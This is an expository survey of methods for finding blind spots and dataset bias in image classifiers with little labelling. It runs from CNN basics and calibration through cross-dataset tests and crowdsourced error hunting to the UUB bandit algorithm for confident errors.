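# Finding Blind Spots and Dataset Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks with Weak Supervision

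## Blind spots, dataset bias and weak supervision explained

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog". Developers train it by running labelled photographs through it and adjusting its internal numbers until the scores agree with the labels. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled photographs that they kept out of training. A CNN can be accurate on the test set and still mislabel a whole kind of image with high confidence. It can also give the correct label by relying on something that merely accompanied that label in the training photographs. Researchers have built methods for finding both problems when the images aren't labelled for every property that might matter.

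Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, illustrate the trouble with a model whose training photographs show only black dogs, and only white and brown cats. Fur colour separates the two classes perfectly in those photographs, so the model may come to depend on colour alone, even though nose shape or whiskers would have done the job. Given a white dog, it returns "cat" with high confidence. (They also built a version of this case from real photographs and searched it for errors.)

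### From pixels to a confidence score

The network receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a 32-by-32-pixel image, which has 3,072 numbers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of numbers learned in training. To apply a 5-by-5-by-3 filter, the layer places it over one patch of the image, multiplies the 75 pairs of numbers, and adds the products and a constant to get a single result. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so the results form a 28-by-28 grid, called a feature map or activation map, with large values wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Each filter produces its own map, so a layer with six filters produces six maps.

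A function then sets the negative values to zero, and the next convolutional layer takes the stack of maps as its input. First-layer filters often come to match edges and colour contrasts, while deeper ones tend to match larger structures such as eyes or letters. Pooling layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest of every four neighbouring values. The network ends with fully connected layers, which *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes as producing the class scores from the activations.

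Just before the scores, the network has reduced the image to one list of numbers, its embedding. Similar images get similar lists, so they lie close together. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, write the network as two functions in a row:

$$g: X \to \mathbb{R}^d, \qquad h: \mathbb{R}^d \to [0,1]$$

Here $g$ turns an image into its embedding of $d$ numbers (the activations of the second-to-last layer), and $h$ turns the embedding into a confidence for one class. The embedding of a white dog may well encode both "pale fur" and "muzzle". The predicted label depends on the weight that $h$ gives to each.

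The usual last step is the softmax function. Teaching notes from Calvin University put it in plain English: make sure the scores aren't negative, then make sure they add up to 1. For a class score $z_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the white dog gets scores of 3.0 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", softmax converts them to about 0.92 and 0.08. The network therefore predicts "cat" with a confidence of about 0.92.

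This confidence score often differs from the actual probability that the prediction is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 predictions made at 0.8, 80 should be correct. The deep networks of that time were not well calibrated. A 110-layer CNN was on average much more confident than it was accurate, whereas an older five-layer one had an average confidence close to its accuracy. Temperature scaling, a correction with a single fitted parameter, worked well on most of their datasets. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied temperature scaling before looking for confident errors, so that the errors it found would be systematic rather than by-products of inflated scores.

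According to Li and colleagues, CNNs dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and transformers, a different design, have taken over since 2021. Many of the methods for finding failures in CNNs also work on transformers, because they need only the model's predicted label and confidence, or an embedding, which transformers also produce.

### Names for the errors and for their causes

Lakkaraju and colleagues sort a model's errors by confidence. A known unknown is an error made with low confidence, and an unknown unknown is an error made with high confidence. The difference matters because people often check only the cases where the model is unsure. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes this routine for photographs that may show a cat. A white dog labelled "cat" with 0.55 confidence may therefore reach a human reviewer, but one labelled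 "cat" with 0.92 confidence will not.

Both terms describe single images. A blind spot is a coherent kind of input on which a model is wrong far more often than elsewhere. In Plumb and colleagues' notation it is a set of images $\Psi$ inside a labelled dataset $D$ such that

$$p(f, \Psi) \ll p(f, D \setminus \Psi)$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $p$ is some measure of performance, such as recall. They set no threshold for "far more often", so some judgement remains. The word "coherent" carries a good deal of weight too. Anyone can gather up all of a network's mistakes and get a set with 0% accuracy, but a blurred cat and a half-hidden dog have nothing in common, and the set gives no guidance about the next photograph. "White dogs" does. So does "tennis rackets without people", the example in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), which asks that another person be able to read the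 description and quickly tell whether a new image belongs.

A blind spot can contain unknown unknowns, known unknowns and some images the network gets right. A confident error can also occur outside any blind spot.

One cause is dataset bias, a pattern in how people collected the images that does not hold where the model will be used. In the example, every dog in the training photographs is black. Fur colour is then a spurious feature, a visual feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not part of the label's meaning. If the network relies on black fur to represent "dog", it has a biased representation. In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018) describe a CNN whose score for "lipstick" hardly changed when they masked the mouth. They also warn that the bias in a representation need not be proportional to the bias in the data.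 A network trained only on black dogs might still depend mostly on muzzles, so looking at the photographs alone is not enough to tell which features it uses.

The vocabulary varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues use "blind spot" when two attributes should be related but are not related inside the CNN. "Missing relationship" is a safer term for this. Medical imaging researchers use "hidden stratification" when a class contains unrecognised subsets that may affect a model's performance.

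### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 400 show white dogs.

| Kind of image | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 9,600 | 9,360 | 97.5% |
| White dogs | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,460 | 94.6% |

The network misclassifies three out of four white dogs, yet its overall accuracy is still 94.6%. White dogs make up 4% of the images and account for 300 of the 540 errors, but no one can see this from the overall accuracy, and a developer could easily attribute the missing 2.9 points to difficult photographs. Checking calibration would not necessarily expose the problem either, because if the network gave all 10,000 answers a confidence of exactly 0.946, it would be perfectly calibrated on this test set by Guo and colleagues' definition.

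The problem is worse if the developers collected the test set in the same way as the training set, because it then contains no white dogs. Measured accuracy is 97.5%, and error analysis on those images cannot reveal the failure. Zhang and colleagues say they don't rely on test images because the images may share the bias. Developers can search a test set for white dogs that are present but unlabelled, but if there are none, they have to bring in new images or examine the network itself.

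Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a real case with higher stakes. Their network was trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on the image. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. The patients without a drain were untreated, and the condition can be fatal for them. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on treated patients.

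### Where a network fails and what its output depends on

Which inputs a network fails on and what it uses to decide are separate questions. They are easy to confuse because, in the white dog and chest drain examples, both seem to have the same answer. In other cases, answering either question may not answer the other.

A network can have a blind spot that isn't caused by a spurious feature. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a CNN that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical fractures, a less common type. They attribute the gap to faint visual evidence and low numbers of cases. Someone who searched that network for spurious features might find none, and it would still miss those fractures.

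A network can also depend on a spurious feature without failing on any images that anyone has checked. In a town where all the dogs are black and none of the cats are, the colour-dependent network would make its usual 2.5% of errors, with no pattern among them. Its dependence on colour would go unnoticed until it encountered a white dog.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other. Suppose a developer discovers that the network does badly on white dogs. Colour is the most obvious explanation, but most of the white dogs in the set may also be small breeds with catlike faces, or may have been standing in snow. To find out whether colour is the cause, the developer has to change it and keep the rest of the image the same. Suppose instead that the developer has established that the network depends on colour. The developer can then predict a failure on black cats, which nobody had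 thought to test, but not the error rate, because other features may outweigh colour in some images, as they evidently do for the 100 white dogs that the network gets right.

### What people have to supply

In full subgroup labelling, the thorough way to check a network, people record fur colour, breed, background, pose and whatever else might matter for every test image, then compute accuracy for each subgroup. With 20 yes-or-no properties, 10,000 images need 200,000 judgements. The deeper difficulty is that people have to choose the properties before they start labelling. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that the labels don't protect against a subclass missing from the list, and Plumb and colleagues object that the developer would have to anticipate every relevant type of error. Dividing the data by attributes already on record doesn't solve this. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure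 Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), it misses failures that come from characteristics of the image signal, which clinical logs leave out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that clinically relevant failures don't always match the metadata available to developers.

Weak supervision here means human input that takes much less work than labelling every image for every relevant property. Elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase usually refers to training a model on easily obtained or imprecise labels. Its forms here range roughly from more human input to less, though the order depends on which labels a developer already has.

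The most demanding form of weak supervision is a limited number of labels on request. An oracle, the person or source that gives an image's true label, answers queries up to a fixed budget. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume no access to the training data or the model's internals. Besides the oracle, they use only the model's predicted labels and confidences on a set of unlabelled images. The difficulty is choosing which images to query. A random sample of 100 of the 10,000 images would contain about four white dogs, three of them misclassified, along with two or three unrelated errors, which would be weak evidence of a pattern. The search therefore has to use each answer to decide where to query next.

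Rules about how attributes relate take less human effort, because their number doesn't grow with the number of images. Zhang and colleagues ask people for statements such as "smiling is not related to black hair" and compare these with the relationships inside the CNN. A network that estimates 40 attributes has 780 attribute pairs, but people need to state only the rules they trust. In the running example, the rule would be that being a dog is not related to having black fur. This rule helps only if the network estimates both species and fur colour, because the comparison needs both as outputs.

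A method that needs class labels but not subgroup labels often requires no new labelling, because the developer already needed class labels to measure accuracy. An algorithm can use these labels to identify dogs that the network misclassified as cats, then search the embedding for clusters of these errors. It doesn't need labels for fur colour, but it can only find errors on white dogs if the labelled set includes them.

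Such an algorithm returns unnamed groups of images, and a person must then inspect each group and say what its images have in common. That may take only minutes, but the groups are not always informative. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the embeddings of their pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had chest drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference that a radiologist could hardly miss. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure barely separated the subclasses they already knew about. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* cautions that a group may contain stray images or fail to capture any concept. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* raises the more basic objection that training pushes a deep network to discard variation irrelevant to the label, so the property behind a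 failure may be missing from the embedding that the algorithm searches.

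## Measuring dataset bias and paying people to find errors, 2011 to 2015

Dataset bias is hard to measure because comparing a dataset with the visual world requires representing that world with another dataset, which may be biased too. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) instead compared datasets with one another. If several datasets sample the same world fairly, it should be hard to train a classifier to tell which one a photograph came from, and a model trained on one should work about as well on the others.

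### Naming the dataset

For the first test, they took 1,000 random images from the training portion of each of 12 well-known datasets. They trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that adds up weighted image features, to identify which dataset an image came from. The features were crude, such as a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail or counts of local edge patterns. On new images, the best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

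Some of this was to be expected, since some of the datasets' creators wanted city scenes and others wanted single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cropped cars from five datasets, and the classifier still got 61%, against 20% for guessing. Among the most recognisable cars, those from Caltech-101 tended to be side views, those from ImageNet included racing cars, and those from LabelMe were often partly hidden by small objects.

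Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with modern networks and much larger datasets. Their main comparison used YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, and CC and DataComp, which both pair web images with text. After training on a million images from each, a modern CNN identified which dataset new images came from with 84.7% accuracy. Guessing among three datasets gives 33.3%, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 39%. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% across all trios from a pool of six datasets. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% on the main trio. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as separate datasets. A network could memorise which training image belonged to which sample, but it did no better than guessing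 on new images.

This does not show what the network picks up. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What remains of each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high spatial frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Object outlines | 73.2% |
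| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1% |
| A map of object classes | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

They conclude that the datasets differ substantially in content and object shape. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp tends to show single objects and digital graphics on clean backgrounds.

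In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute this kind of interpretation. The datasets differ in the original size of their images, and shrinking an image to fit the network leaves traces that depend on that size. They gave three networks trained to tell the same three datasets apart 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. They also trained networks on only the difference between each image and a copy that they had shrunk and enlarged again. These networks were 88–89% accurate, slightly better than networks trained on the images themselves. They then grouped the original images by their embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

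The texture test is good evidence that networks use traces of image size. The difference images are weaker evidence, because subtracting a blurred copy leaves the edges of objects as well as the traces. The 47% doesn't establish that the datasets have nearly the same contents. A clustering algorithm splits images along whatever varies most, which might be indoor against outdoor scenes in all three datasets, and it can miss a smaller but real difference. One-sentence captions, which contain no pixels, were enough for 63.8% accuracy, which suggests that the contents do differ. The datasets probably differ in both content and traces of image size, so the 84.7% can't be read as a measure of content alone.

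Either kind can become a spurious feature. Suppose a developer collects cat photographs from one website and dog photographs from another. The traces of each site's resizing would then correlate with the labels as closely as fur colour does in the white dog example, and people looking through the photographs would probably not notice them.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

To test whether a dataset's signature affects models trained for other tasks, Torralba and Efros trained car and person classifiers on each of six datasets and tested every classifier on all six. They trained each classifier on 500 images that contained the object and 2,000 that didn't. They measured average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks images that contain the object above those that don't. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would score about 5 on their test sets.

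Classifiers had an average precision of 53.4 for cars when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. For people, it fell from 43.7 to 23.4. The average precision of detectors, which also have to locate the object, fell from 72.4 to 44.8 for cars and from 71.1 to 45.6 for people.

The datasets contributed very unequally to these averages. A car classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on its own test images and averaged 26.7 on the other datasets, while one trained on PASCAL dropped only from 35.2 to 32.6. The person classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets than on its own, 33.9 against 20.7, because some of the other test sets were much easier. Comparing training sets on the same test set is therefore safer. On ImageNet's car images, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 and those trained on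 the other five datasets averaged 29.4.

Torralba and Efros suggest four causes. Collectors choose certain kinds of image, photographers tend to frame objects in similar ways (in an image search for "mug", almost every handle points right), and labellers disagree about what a category covers. The fourth cause, which they thought had received the least attention, is the choice of images without the object. Boats nearly always appear on water, so a classifier can learn to rely on water as a spurious feature unless the training set also has many rivers and lakes with no boats. They couldn't test that directly, but they tested car detectors against background images from all six datasets instead of only their own. Average precision dropped by 16–20% for three of the detectors, which suggests they had confused unfamiliar backgrounds with cars. The other three lost little or nothing.

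They also put an exchange rate on training images. Let $AP^j_i(n)$ be the average precision on dataset $j$'s test images after training on $n$ examples from dataset $i$. The value $\alpha$ of an example from $i$, measured in examples from $j$, is the number that satisfies

$$AP^j_j(n) = AP^j_i(n/\alpha)$$

"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" estimated that one LabelMe car was as useful as 0.26 of a PASCAL car for training a detector tested on PASCAL. Modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL cars would take ten times as many PASCAL cars, or about 50,000 LabelMe cars. Data from another dataset therefore helps, but a developer needs much more of it.

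The problem also affects networks newer than the classifiers of 2011. The newer datasets have no common set of object labels, so Liu and He trained networks to match altered views of the same image and compared their losses, where lower is better. On each of the six test sets, the network trained on the matching dataset had the lowest loss. Training on an equal mixture of all six datasets gave the lowest average loss, 1.871, compared with 1.912 for the best single dataset. It's hard to tell from these losses how many more mistakes a classifier would make, so they are weaker evidence of practical harm than the performance drops measured in 2011.

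### Paying people to beat the machine

A cross-dataset test needs a second labelled dataset, and it measures an average drop in performance without identifying which inputs cause it. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find individual errors. Their two models classified web pages, not images. One flagged hate speech and the other adult content, so that advertisers could avoid those pages. The journal version appeared in 2015, in volume 6 of the *Journal of Data and Information Quality*.

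The errors that worried them were rare. Less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If a model correctly classifies about 95% of the pages in each class, someone checking random pages has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the model passed as harmless. Those 20,000 pages also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the model flagged by mistake. Checking the pages on which the model is unsure turns up errors faster, but those errors are known unknowns.

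So they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit addresses of pages that the model would get wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error that other people confirmed. The task took several attempts to design. At first, workers had to wait minutes or hours for a verdict and couldn't tell whether they were doing well. Once the system showed the model's answer immediately, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the model had flagged, because these were easy to find. Some submitted random addresses and always claimed the model was wrong. The researchers then split the job into two tasks, one for objectionable pages that the model passed and another for harmless pages that it flagged.

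They also changed the payment so that the bonus rose with the model's confidence in its error. A mistake made with close to 100% confidence earned the worker the full 50 cents, and one made with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. A correct answer from the model also earned the worker a small bonus if the model's confidence had been low. This gave workers a direct reason to look for unknown unknowns.

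For comparison, people checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of the model's confidence. This is a stronger baseline than checking pages purely at random, because it includes more of the uncertain pages. For hate speech, the model misclassified 27% of the pages workers submitted, against 9% of the pages in the sample. For adult content, it misclassified just over 25% of the submissions and 16% of the sample.

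These percentages probably overstate how good the workers were at finding errors. Workers saw the model's answer before submitting, so they could drop any page that it had classified correctly, whereas every page in the random sample counted. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much effort it took to find each error. The severity of the errors is more informative. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the model had classified an objectionable page as harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the random sample were near misses.

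Attenberg and colleagues then tested whether the workers had found isolated errors or whole kinds of page that the model got wrong. They trained a new classifier on the errors alone, to separate the objectionable pages that the model had passed from the harmless ones it had flagged. The classifier did well on errors it had not been trained on, which suggests that the errors had something in common. It also did better than a classifier trained in the same way on pages from the random sample. Neither classifier worked well on the other's pages, so the workers had found different kinds of error from those in the random sample.

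They take this as evidence that confident errors cluster. Some of the clustering may come from the workers, since someone who earns 50 cents for finding a page has an incentive to submit similar ones. Even so, the observation matters for any search with a limited number of labels, because if confident errors cluster, finding one is a reason to check similar inputs next.

### Predicting and describing failures of vision systems

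Neither the workers nor the new classifier gave developers a readable description of the failures. Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, set out to generate one automatically for vision systems. A face recognition system, for example, might come with a warning that it is likely to fail if the image is blurry, the face isn't frontal, or the person is a young white woman with heavy make-up.

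Bansal and colleagues represent each image by attributes that people can name, such as "blurry" or "frontal", and group the misclassified images by those attributes. They do this with logistic regression, which weights each attribute by how well it helps predict a failure. An L1 penalty, proportional to the total size of the weights, pushes many of them to zero, so each description mentions only a few attributes. They call the result a specification sheet. On faces and animal species, the sheets predicted failures on new images better than several baselines, and people without training could follow them easily.

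The sheets require each image to be labelled with its true class and a value for each attribute. As with full subgroup labelling, someone has to choose the attributes beforehand.

In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (2014), Peng Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to estimate, from the image itself, how well a vision system would perform on it. Training requires a record of how well the system did on each image, which usually means having the correct answers, but it doesn't require named attributes or other descriptions of what the images show. The developer gets a warning about a particular image but no explanation of what the failures have in common.

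Both 2014 methods learn only from failures that someone has already found in labelled images. Beat the Machine can uncover new kinds of failure, but only if a worker thinks of a suitable page and looks for it. No algorithm searched unlabelled inputs for confident errors using a limited number of labels until Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed one in 2016.

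## Searching for confident errors with few labels, 2016 to 2017

In *Discovering Blind Spots of Predictive Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used an algorithm to find confident errors. People only label the inputs that the algorithm selects, whereas workers in Beat the Machine had to think of inputs that might fool the model. The algorithm uses each label to decide what to select next. The 2016 paper was the first version of *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, published in February 2017.

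### What the search starts from

The algorithm treats the model as a black box and uses only its predicted labels and confidences. The developer chooses a critical class, a label that has serious consequences when assigned wrongly, and a confidence threshold, which Lakkaraju and colleagues set at 0.65. The algorithm searches only the inputs that the model assigned to the critical class with confidence above the threshold.

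In the white dog example, the critical class is "cat". The search includes a white dog that the model labelled "cat" with 0.92 confidence, but not one labelled "cat" with 0.55 confidence. It also excludes a black cat that the model labelled "dog", whatever the confidence. Finding that error would take a separate search with "dog" as the critical class.

The oracle answers at most $B$ queries. The utility of querying input $x_t$ at step $t$ is

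$$u(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[o(x_t) \neq c] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x_t)$$

The first term is 1 if the true label $o(x_t)$ differs from the critical class $c$, and 0 if the model was right. The cost lies between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Lakkaraju and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.2$ and gave every image a cost of 1, so a query that found an error scored 0.8 and any other query scored $-0.2$. For text, they gave longer passages a higher cost.

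The aim is to pick the $B$ queries with the highest total utility. For images, this means finding as many errors as possible, since every query costs the same. An error earns the full reward even if it is nearly identical to the last one. Bansal and Weld (2018) later objected to this in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*.

### Two assumptions

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that confident errors clump together, as they seemed to in Attenberg and colleagues' experiment. If the errors were scattered at random, a search guided by earlier labels would do no better than random sampling.

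They also need features that separate the clumps from inputs the model gets right. Suppose the features recorded only the colours in each photograph. White dogs would be grouped with white cats, and brown dogs with brown cats. If dogs were equally common in both groups, the groups would have the same error rate. The algorithm would then have no basis for choosing between them, even though the model fails on nearly every white dog.

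A developer would have trouble telling these two problems apart, because in both cases the queries turn up errors at about the same rate as a random sample. That could mean that the model has no blind spots or that the features are unsuited to finding them.

### Dividing the inputs into groups

The first step, Descriptive Space Partitioning, groups inputs that the model probably treats alike. The algorithm can't look inside the model, so it groups inputs if they have similar features and the model gave them similar confidence. If the model is wrong about one input in a group, it is likely to be wrong about the others.

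The algorithm begins with a list of candidate patterns. Each pattern is a combination of feature values, such as "white patch present and pointed-ear patch absent", and it covers every input that matches. Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding combinations that occur often, can produce the list. The partitioning algorithm then calculates a weight for each pattern $q$ from five terms:

$$w(q) = \lambda_1 g_1 - \lambda_2 g_2 + \lambda_3 g_3 - \lambda_4 g_4 + \lambda_5 g_5$$

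- $g_1$ adds up the distances between the features of the covered inputs and their own average.
- $g_2$ adds up the distances between the features of the covered inputs and the averages of all the other patterns.
- $g_3$ is the same as $g_1$, but for confidence.
- $g_4$ is the same as $g_2$, but for confidence.
- $g_5$ is the number of feature values in the pattern.

A pattern has a low weight if its inputs are close to one another and far from the other groups, and if its description is short. The $\lambda$ values set the importance of each term. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the values that gave the lowest total weight on 5% of the inputs that the model had assigned to the critical class. This tuning requires no true labels.

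The task is then to choose the set of patterns with the lowest total weight that covers every input. This is the weighted set cover problem. A city faces the same problem when it chooses the cheapest set of fire stations that puts every street within reach of one. Weighted set cover is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast algorithm that always finds the best answer.

Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the pattern that covers the most uncovered inputs per unit of weight until every input is covered. For example, it picks a pattern that covers 40 new images at a weight of 10 over one that covers 60 at a weight of 20. If an input matches several chosen patterns, the algorithm assigns it to the group with the nearest average.

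For $N$ inputs, the greedy answer's total weight is at most about $\ln N$ times the lowest possible. This guarantee is loose, since $\ln N$ is already 8.5 for 5,000 images. It also holds only if all the weights are positive, which depends on the $\lambda$ values because the formula subtracts two of its terms. Most importantly, a low total weight doesn't ensure that the errors are concentrated in a few groups.

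Each group's pattern serves as its description, which is an advantage over ordinary clustering. Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh's specification sheets required people to name the attributes beforehand, whereas these patterns can use any features the inputs already have. For photographs, someone still has to look at the image patches in a pattern to work out what they show.

### Choosing where to query next

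The algorithm now has to divide its queries among $K$ groups with unknown error rates. If it samples every group heavily, it wastes labels on groups with few errors, but if it settles on one group too early, it may miss one with more errors. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payouts.

Lakkaraju and colleagues call their solution Bandit for Unknown Unknowns, or UUB. It queries one random input from each group, then repeatedly chooses the group $i$ with the highest value of

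$$\bar{u}_t(i) + b_t(i)$$

where $\bar{u}_t(i)$ is the average utility of the queries in that group so far, and $b_t(i)$ is a bonus that is larger for groups with fewer queries. The bonus brings the algorithm back to a group that had bad luck on its first few queries. This is the usual upper confidence bound approach, known as UCB.

Standard UCB assumes that each arm's chance of giving a reward stays the same. Here that chance changes, because the algorithm never queries the same image twice. If a group of 10 images contains six errors, its error rate is 60%. After two queries that both find errors, four of the remaining eight images are errors, and the rate falls to 50%.

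Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, had already studied arms whose payouts change abruptly. They measured regret, the reward a policy loses compared with always choosing the best arm. They showed that if a policy's regret grows only logarithmically when payouts are fixed, as standard UCB's does, then its regret over $T$ plays is at least of order $T/\log T$ when payouts change abruptly, which is almost as bad as losing a fixed amount on every play. They also analysed two alternatives that come close to the best possible rate. Discounted UCB gives older results less weight, and sliding-window UCB uses only the most recent ones.

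Discounted UCB reduces the weight of a result at every step, even if the algorithm has been querying other groups in the meantime. A group's error rate changes only when the algorithm queries that group, however, and the change is larger in a small group. UUB uses a discount that reflects both facts. Let $N_i$ be the original size of group $i$ and $m_i(t)$ the number of queries that it has received by step $t$. A result from step $j$ then has the weight

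$$\vartheta^i_{j,t} = \frac{N_i - m_i(t)}{N_i - m_i(j)}$$

which is the number of images left now divided by the number left just after that query. (The sentence that introduces this equation in the published paper has the ratio upside down, which would give the oldest results the most weight.)

Take a group of 10 images that has received three queries, of which the first two found errors and the third didn't. Leaving out the query cost, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. There were nine images left after the first query, eight after the second and seven after the third, so the weights are 7/9, 7/8 and 1. The discounted average is

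$$\frac{\frac{7}{9}\cdot 1 + \frac{7}{8}\cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0}{\frac{7}{9}+\frac{7}{8}+1} \approx 0.62$$

compared with a plain average of 0.67. In a group of 200 images, the same three results would give 0.665, because three queries hardly change a group of that size.

The discount affects the bonus too. If $n_t(i)$ is the sum of the weights for group $i$, the bonus is

$$b_t(i) = \sqrt{\frac{2 \log \sum_k n_t(k)}{n_t(i)}}$$

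The three queries in the small group count as only 2.65, so its bonus is larger. If these are the only two groups, the small one gets 0.62 + 1.14 = 1.76 and the large one gets 0.66 + 1.08 = 1.74. The algorithm therefore queries the small group next, even though the discount lowered its average.

It's not clear that the discounted average is a better estimate than the plain one. The algorithm picks images at random within a group, so the order of the errors contains no information about the images that are left. Yet the discounted average is 0.71 for rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0.62 for rewards of 1, 1, 0. The plain average also needs no correction for the errors already removed. If two of three queries find errors, the estimate is about 6.7 errors among the original 10 images, which leaves 4.7 among the remaining seven, or 67% again. If UUB does better than standard UCB in practice, the larger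 bonus for shrinking groups may be the reason.

The 2016 version of the paper also includes a theorem that UUB's regret matches the lower bound for changing payouts up to a factor of $\sqrt{B}\log B$. At a budget of 1,000 queries that factor is over 200, so the experiments are much better evidence of how well the method works.

### Four datasets with known gaps

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on a set of photographs, two sets of sentences and a set of Amazon reviews. They split each of the first three sets into equal training and test halves, and left whole kinds of input out of the training half. For the Amazon reviews, they trained the models on one type of product and tested them on another.

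| Dataset | Size | Gap in the training data | Critical class | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog photographs | 25,000 | Only black dogs, and no black cats | Cat | Decision tree, logistic regression |
| Movie review sentences | 10,000 | Some groups of negative sentences removed | Positive | Decision tree, support vector machine |
| Subjective and objective sentences | 10,000 | Some groups of sentences removed | Objective | Decision tree, random forest |
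| Amazon reviews | 50,000 | Electronics only, with books as test data | Positive | Decision tree, neural network |

They represented each photograph by its super-pixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each feature was 1 if a particular super-pixel was present and 0 if absent. The main results are for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. An appendix tests each of the other models on one dataset.

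The budget was 20% of the search space, which could still be a large number of labels. If the model had confidently classified 5,000 photographs as cats, the budget would have allowed 1,000 labels.

**Did the errors end up in a few groups?** Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this by entropy. If $U_p$ is the number of confident errors in group $p$ and $U$ is the total, the entropy is

$$-\sum_p \frac{U_p}{U} \log_2 \frac{U_p}{U}$$

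The entropy is 0 if all the errors are in one group and 4 if they are spread evenly over 16 groups. On all four datasets, their partitioning had lower entropy than k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, whether k-means used the features, the confidence scores, or both, one after the other.

Entropy can be misleading here because it ignores the size of the groups. Putting every image into one group would give a perfect score of 0 but would be useless for the search. A better baseline is a random partition with the same number and sizes of groups, and the method's entropy was 32–37% lower than this across the datasets. If the random partition had an entropy of 4, a 35% reduction would be like going from 16 equally affected groups to about six. The errors were therefore concentrated, but still spread over several groups.

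To test separately how well UUB chose groups, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the same groups to UUB and to other bandit algorithms and compared their cumulative regret. The alternatives included random and greedy choices, standard UCB, sliding-window UCB and discounted UCB with three discount factors. UUB had the lowest regret on the photographs and both sets of sentences. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB with a factor of 0.5 did slightly better. Unlike UUB, though, discounted UCB requires a developer to choose the factor without knowing which value works best, and its performance depended on that choice.

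They also show how UUB divided its queries among three groups of photographs. Judging by their super-pixels, the groups were white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. UUB queried the white cats least, since the training photographs had included white cats and the model made few errors on them. It queried the chihuahuas often at first and stopped when it had queried every photograph in that group. The utility function rewards these repeated queries, but a developer would probably have recognised the problem with white chihuahuas long before UUB had queried them all.

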